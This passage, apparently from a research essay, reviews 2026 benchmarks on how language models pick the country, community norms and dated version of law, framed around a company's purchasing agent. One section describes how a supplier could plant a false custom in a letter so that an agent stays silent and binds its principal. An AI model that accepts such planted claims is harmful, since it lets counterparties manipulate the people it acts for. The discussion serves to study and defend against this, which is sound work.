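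AULA is still a design, and Blycha and colleagues list its formal specification, threat model and empirical validation among the open questions. Until it has a threat model, nobody can say how well its records would resist an agent or a company that wanted to falsify them. The software also hasn't been tested, so we don't know how often it would identify the right law, or whether it could do so fast enough for an agent that sends a message every few seconds.

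They also list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. A German repair firm that had never joined the registry could still send a letter confirming a £40,000 contract, and a court would judge the English company's silence by the ordinary rules. Without waiting for a registry, the English company could start recording the five fields now for every cross-border deal above £10,000, and each month replay a sample of those deals with the provider's country changed.

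## Tests of whether models find the right place, community and date

The English company can learn something about its own agent by replaying old deals with the provider's country changed. Researchers published several larger tests of language models in 2026. Most of them score a model's written answers to questions rather than an agent's actions in a live deal. The questions are also tidier than real correspondence, so a failure on these tests is stronger evidence than a success.

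### The country a model assumes

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested what models do when nobody names a country. They wrote 60 short topics about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed every mention of a country, statute or agency. A bilingual researcher then produced a matching version in Mandarin Chinese.

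Seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones, answered questions on each topic in both languages. Each model was tested under three conditions: with no system prompt, with one asking for a direct and concise answer, and with one demanding a single best answer. An annotator labelled each of the 2,520 answers by hand with the country whose rules it used. A second annotator relabelled 150 of them and agreed with the first in 83 per cent of cases.

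| Models and language | No system prompt: US rules | No system prompt: Chinese rules | Single answer demanded: US rules | Single answer demanded: Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American models, English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| American models, Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 0.0% | 58.8% |
| Chinese models, English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 81.1% | 0.6% |
| Chinese models, Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 5.6% | 46.1% |

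Most of the remaining answers compared several countries or stayed general. When required to give a single answer, the seven models together applied US rules in 74.5 per cent of English cases and Chinese rules in 53.3 per cent of Chinese cases. The language of the question mattered more than the developer's country. When Chinese models had to give a single answer in English, they applied US rules more often than American models did, though without that requirement they applied them less often. In every model and under every system prompt, US rules were more common in answers to English questions and Chinese rules in answers to Chinese questions.

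An agent's situation is usually closer to the single-answer condition, because it has to either reply to a letter or leave it unanswered, whereas a chatbot can describe how five countries treat silence.

These results are a reason to name the legal system in an instruction rather than trust the model to infer it. The language somebody types in is not a connecting factor under Rome I, and it is a poor guide to which rules apply to a Chinese speaker who pays tax in Canada. It is also a poor guide for the English company, which shares its language with the country whose rules models seem to favour. Wang and Suresh cite a trade magazine's report of accountants correcting AI-generated advice that had applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers.

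The topics were bare noun phrases, so they gave the models no other context. A model that knew the provider was in Hamburg might have chosen German law. Wang and Suresh also could not separate the effect of language from the effects of the translated wording or of hidden location settings that providers may add. They did not measure whether anyone relied on what the models wrote.

### Right conclusions under the wrong law

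Models do much better when the question names the legal system. For *CROSSLEX*, Yang and colleagues wrote 385 sets of facts covering 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. From these they built 6,149 questions about the outcome in China, California and Germany. The facts don't hint at a country, and the questions take one of these forms:

- **Single system:** the question names one legal system and asks for the outcome there.
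- **Joint choice:** each option is a complete bundle with an outcome for all three systems, and the model picks a bundle.
- **Matching:** the model gets a pool of conclusions and has to assign one to each system.

The table gives accuracy on the test questions. For matching, an answer counts only if all three assignments are right.

| Model | Single system | Joint choice | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
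| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

A model can choose the right bundle by identifying only one of its conclusions as correct. For example, a model might correctly identify that in China the 16-year-old's purchase of an online membership may depend on the guardian's ratification. If only one bundle includes this conclusion, the model can pick that bundle without evaluating its other conclusions. In the matching task, the model has to place each conclusion separately. The Chinese and German conclusions are easy to swap because both involve an adult's approval.

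Yang and colleagues conclude that recognising a legal rule and keeping it tied to the legal system it comes from are different abilities. This seems right for a model like Llama, which placed 77.8 per cent of the Californian conclusions correctly but only 42.4 per cent of the Chinese ones.

Confusion between two similar rules explains GPT-5.6's errors less well, because a model that confused two rules would usually still get the third right. GPT-5.6 got the Chinese conclusion right in 47.6 per cent of matching questions, the Californian one in 46.6 per cent and the German one in 50.7 per cent. It got all three right in 43.7 per cent. If these figures cover the same questions, the individual scores exceed the all-correct score by 3.9, 2.9 and 7.0 points, so at most 13.8 per cent of its answers were partly right and at least 42.5 per cent had all three conclusions wrong.

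The team sent a question to the legal reviewers only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 had all agreed on the answer and cited suitable sources. This makes it even stranger that the successors of two of those models failed more than half of the matching questions. Some of these failures may come from misreading the task or its answer format. This selection process probably also removed many hard questions, so the near-perfect scores in the first two columns likely overstate the models' ability.

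Models also cited the wrong law for correct answers. Yang and colleagues scored citations with F1, which penalises both missing and extra sources. GPT-5.6 scored 60.0 out of 100 on the single-system questions and 18.7 on matching. An auditor who finds a plausible statute in an agent's log should therefore check that it belongs to the right country.

The first column is encouraging for a principal who names one legal system, though less so with a small model. Qwen3-8B answered 94.8 per cent of single-system questions correctly for China but only 57.1 per cent for Germany. The matching results give reason for caution about strategies that need several laws at once, such as complying with every system that might apply, or applying one law to a guarantee and another to its form. An agent could query its model about each system separately and combine the answers with ordinary code, though Yang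 and colleagues did not test this.

Neither study tests whether a model can work out which law applies, the step that decides the £40,000 dispute. Wang and Suresh gave models no facts from which to choose a law, and Yang and colleagues named the legal systems for them. A test of this step would state where the parties live, where they perform the contract and which court is likely to hear a dispute, and then leave the model to choose the law.

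### Everyday norms in 90 societies

No statute book records a community's practices, so an agent new to a society relies at first on what its model learned in training. Eriksson and colleagues compared that knowledge with results from their survey of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating, from −2.5 (inappropriate) to +2.5 (appropriate), asking each question five times.

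The models underestimated how much societies differed. For each scenario, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's 90 estimates by the standard deviation of the 90 survey averages. The mean ratio was 49 per cent for GPT-5, 43 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 47 per cent for the other two. So if the survey averages for a scenario had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the standard deviation of a model's estimates would typically be less than 0.3.

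The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting. A model could underestimate every difference and still put the societies in the right order, so the researchers measured this separately with a correlation across societies. The average correlation ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 1 is perfect. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation between societies. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised the range only to 0.26 to 0.40.

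Models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about differences over vulgarity, so these differences appear more often in training data. Business norms, such as how soon to answer a supplier, seem closer to ordinary behaviour. If so, a purchasing agent would have to follow the kind of norms that models handle worst.

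When the researchers named no society, the models defaulted to their own picture of American norms, which did not quite match the actual norms. Three of the four models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when the ratings were compared with survey answers from 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness, depending on the model.

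In a smaller test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, asking in the local language helped a little. It raised the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.12 and widened the differences between societies, but these were still too small. No model recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

The survey averages are an imperfect benchmark because they come from convenience samples, mostly of students. The models also mostly used little or no extended reasoning. These weaknesses could explain some of the gap, but before testing the last three models, the researchers registered a prediction that they would understate differences, and all three did.

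This is a problem for the view that an agent should follow the community's practice, at least if the agent assumes it already knows that practice. It strengthens the case for asking people or watching what they do. But learning norms by watching is hard for models, which often failed at it in Li and colleagues' simulated cafés and shops.

### When somebody states a false custom

An agent often reads about a custom in a message or a retrieved document. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such a statement is wrong. Its benchmark, CultureLens, contains 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries, based on the Cultural Atlas, an online guide. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the guide, the host should put it aside to open later. In the false version of the custom, people open presents immediately.

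Three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters wrote advice for each scenario, and two other language models judged whether the advice matched the documented custom. The table's last two rows come from a smaller sample of 400 scenarios (200 for Qwen).

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country or custom | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
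| Country and true custom | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false custom | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |
| Country and false custom, credited to a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Country and false custom, followed by the user's doubt | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

The false statement did more harm than having no information. Naming the country increased the harm for Llama and Gemma. Llama resisted a false custom in 28.4 per cent of cases without the country and in 17.9 per cent with it, perhaps because the claim then seemed to describe a real place.

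The models still had the right answer available after reading the false custom, but they gave the custom more weight. Arif and colleagues selected scenarios that Llama had answered correctly from the country alone. After reading the false custom, it answered only 25.5 per cent of them correctly. When the researchers blocked the parts of the network through which the answer draws on the words of the false custom, the figure rose to 88.9 per cent.

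A supplier could exploit this. Suppose the German provider had added to its letter, "As is customary in our industry, no reply is necessary." An agent that accepted this claim would not reply, and under German law its silence could bind the company. The company might escape by showing that the provider had acted dishonestly, but going to court would be expensive.

Models' tendency to accept a stated norm also helps a principal who wants to give a word a private meaning. If the company defines "commit" in its instructions, the model will probably use that definition. But a designer has to make sure the model doesn't place the same trust in text from the other side, particularly when that text cites an official-looking source.

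All prompts in CultureLens were in English, and the guide treats each country as having one culture. Larger commercial models may be better at rejecting false claims about customs. The best of the three models was also the largest, but it accepted the false claim almost every time a source was attached.

The benchmark offers some evidence that models recognise norms more often than they use them. Given only the country, the models picked the documented behaviour from two options in 75.6 to 87.3 per cent of cases, but their written advice matched it in only 58.2 to 74.5 per cent. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate how often a model will follow a norm when it writes an email.

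### Old cases and new statutes

China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, inheritance and other matters. New law generally does not apply retroactively, so courts still applied the old statutes to many earlier events when ruling on them years later. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such judgments to test whether models can find the right version of the law.

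The TALD-Bench benchmark has 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. The model reads the facts and the claimant's demands, but not the court's reasoning, and lists the provisions that apply. Its score is the number of provisions it gets right, including the version, divided by the number that either the model or the court listed. For example, if the court applied two provisions and the model names both but picks the wrong version of one, it scores 0.5.

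Huang and colleagues tested nine models on samples of 100 new-law cases and 100 old-law cases, repeated four times. Every model scored above 0.70 on new-law cases and below 0.25 on old-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had the widest gap, scoring 0.82 on new-law cases and 0.014 on old-law cases, close to what a program would score if it cited the Civil Code every time. Between 69 and 94 per cent of each model's errors, weighted by the number of laws in the case, came from applying the Code where an earlier statute governed.

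The models mostly knew both versions of the law and the rule for choosing between them, but didn't apply the rule to a case unless something prompted them to. In a separate quiz, they correctly identified whether a provision came from the Code or an older statute in 88 to 100 per cent of 50 questions. They also answered more than 80 per cent of 16 questions on the transition rules correctly.

Better general reasoning did not solve the problem either. In the main comparison of settings, the small Qwen3-30B model without its thinking mode had the highest old-law score, 0.292. The corresponding model with thinking switched on scored 0.020.

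Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.28 and 0.32 on old-law cases, depending on its reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.41 at medium effort but only 0.33 at maximum effort.

An agent with this bias would do very well in an audit that checked only recent deals. For the choice between fixed and moving references, the result is mainly evidence against leaving the date unstated. A principal who names an earlier version should get better results, since the models could recognise the versions when asked, though Huang and colleagues did not test such an instruction. A moving reference can also fail, because "the law that governs this contract" can mean a repealed statute, and the models tended to read the phrase as meaning the current one.

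A model can also apply law that is out of date. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote questions about German statutes that had changed after a model's training ended. In one, a tenant sends an email on 20 February 2025 objecting to the end of a lease. The objection needed a handwritten signature until the end of 2024, but since then an email has been enough. A model with no access to the new law would tell this tenant to send a letter, or tell the landlord that the objection is invalid.

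Other questions need an older version of the law. In one example, set in March 2017, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver who seems drunk, without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful then, but a change to the law that August would have permitted it. A language model generated 697 questions of these kinds, and two senior law students and a lawyer accepted 312 of them.

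### Reminding the model about time

Huang and colleagues tried two additions to the system prompt. In a weak hint, they told the model to consider when events happened and whether the law applies retroactively. A strong hint added a short summary of China's transition rules. The table gives scores on old-law cases for models in their reasoning modes, at medium effort for GPT-5.4 and Gemini and maximum effort for Claude.

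| Model | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.131 | 0.503 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.196 | 0.472 | 0.486 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.020 | 0.350 | 0.395 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.080 | 0.337 | 0.435 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.148 | 0.330 | 0.323 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.093 | 0.280 | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |

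Every model in the table improved, and for most of them the weak hint produced most of the gain, though it is only a sentence or two long and contains no legal rule. But models gained much less without their reasoning modes, and the Qwen3-30B model that had done well without a hint fell from 0.292 to 0.164 with the strong one. Even the best scores were only about half the maximum.

The hint experiments used only old-law cases. A hint that made a model less likely to apply any new statute would raise these scores but cause errors in cases where the new law applies, and the table would not show those errors. There is some reason to worry about this, because when GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to low effort, its old-law score rose from 0.12 to 0.41 but its new-law score fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Before adding such a hint to an agent's instructions, the company should test it on recent deals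 too.

### Filtering sources by date

Prior and colleagues took the choice of version partly out of the model's hands. Their system works as follows:

1. A program finds the date in the question by matching a text pattern.
2. The language model names the statute that applies.
3. The system discards every version of that statute that was not in force on the date.
4. It selects relevant sections, either by comparing their text with the question or by having the model read the table of contents.
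5. The model answers from the full text of those sections.

They compared this with the model's own memory and with ordinary web search. The table gives the share of answers whose outcome a language-model judge rated fully correct. The judge's scores mostly agreed with a legal expert's on a sample of 192 answers. The table leaves out a third set of questions, which required several provisions at once.

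| Questions and model | Memory only | Web search | Date filter, similar text | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed after training: ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Changed after training: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| Older version governs: ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Older version governs: Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% | 81.4% |
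| Older version governs: DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% | 44.2% |

The date filter beat both alternatives in every row. The system's method for finding sections within the permitted versions made little difference. Accuracy dropped substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the filter on a subset of the questions, so the gain did not come from retrieval alone.

The scores from memory overstate the models' ability, because many questions have yes-or-no answers that a model can guess. ChatGPT-5.1 got the outcome right in 40 per cent of cases after a change in the law, but the judge found none of its legal reasoning fully correct. The model also rarely indicated that it lacked information.

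Web search made ChatGPT-5.2 slightly worse at applying older law. Models with web search also scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (on a 0-to-1 scale) for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. Search engines favour current pages, which usually suits people but not someone who needs a statute as it stood in 2012. An agent told to "look up the law" would have the same bias.

These results support storing dated versions of the rules, as a designer would for reviewed updates. They do not show that a filter can choose which date applies, because the questions were built around a fact date that pattern matching could find, whereas a real file contains the dates of an offer, a signature, a delivery and a complaint. Huang and colleagues note that date filtering alone cannot determine which events are legally decisive.

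The German office lease agreed by email in December 2024 was subject to the old rule until the start of 2026 and to the new one after that. If the landlord gives notice in March 2026, a filter set to the date of the lease returns the wrong rule. A filter set to the current date returns the right one, but it would return the wrong one for a notice given in the summer of 2025. The agent needs both versions of the rule and the transitional provision.

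A reminder can prompt a model to consider which date matters, and a filter can then supply the text for that date. Using both seems sensible, but neither team tested them together. Better sources helped less with choosing between jurisdictions. Yang and colleagues gave models a search tool for Chinese, Californian and German law, and it barely improved the score that requires both a correct answer and suitable sources.

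### Asking, stating the assumption and retraining

Wang and Suresh recommend that a system ask for the user's location when a question depends on it. If the system has to answer first, they recommend that it start by stating which country's rules it assumes. They tested neither remedy, so there are no figures to compare with those for hints and filters.

Asking should work well when the principal knows the missing fact. It works less well if the agent asks which law applies. A manager at the English company might answer "English law", but German law would still govern the provider's services under Rome I. The agent would do better to ask where the provider has its central administration and which office handled the deal, then apply the choice-of-law rules itself. Wang and Suresh also acknowledge that frequent questions are a burden, particularly for newcomers who don't know a country's terms.

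Stating the assumption takes less effort. Somebody in Toronto who reads "this answer assumes US federal tax law" can see at once that the answer is no use to them. But this only works if someone reads the statement before the agent acts on the assumption. If an agent writes "assuming US law, no reply is needed" in its log and then leaves the letter unanswered, nobody is warned in time. The statement would be more useful in the agent's first email to the provider, who could then object.

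Arif and colleagues tried retraining models to resist false customs. They first trained the models on correct answers for each country, which improved ordinary advice but weakened resistance to false customs. Llama's resistance fell from 17.3 to 5.7 per cent, apparently because it had learned to follow its prompt more closely. The researchers then added examples in which the right answer corrects a false statement. Resistance rose to between 85 and 93 per cent in all three models, including for eight countries left out of the training.

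Retraining also caused a loss of 5 to 7 percentage points in cases where the stated custom was true. That may be acceptable for a claim in a supplier's letter, but it is harder to accept when the agent corrects a customer who describes a real custom of their own community. Expressing doubt in the prompt had a similar effect without retraining, at least for Qwen, so a designer could start by having the system mark every claim from the other side as unverified.

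### From answers to actions

In 2024, the CASA benchmark tested language-model agents on shopping and discussion websites where some requests or pages conflicted with cultural or social norms. The models noticed fewer than 10 per cent of these conflicts while browsing, but did much better when answering questions. This was an early sign that good performance at answering questions may not carry over to acting as an agent. Those models are long out of date, so the 10 per cent figure is no guide to current agents.

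More recent tests let models act, but under simpler conditions. Studies by Li et al. and Wynn et al. placed newcomers in a single community with invented norms. Cao et al. recorded agents' unauthorised actions and afterwards matched them to legal provisions. None of these studies gave an agent the same task under two legal systems and checked whether its behaviour changed.

The published results still suggest that the English company's agent would be likely to miss that German law might matter. If its instructions named no law, an English prompt might lead it to apply American rules. Like English law, these generally do not treat silence as acceptance, so the agent would see no reason to answer the provider's letter. A strong model would probably describe the German rule on confirmation letters correctly if asked directly about German law.

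The hints about dates worked because they prompted models to apply a rule they had already learned. A similar line in the company's instructions, such as "before leaving a supplier's letter unanswered, check whose law decides what silence means", might do the same for jurisdiction. Huang and colleagues leave open whether models have comparable default biases about jurisdiction. Nobody has measured whether such a reminder would get the agent to send the email that protects the company.
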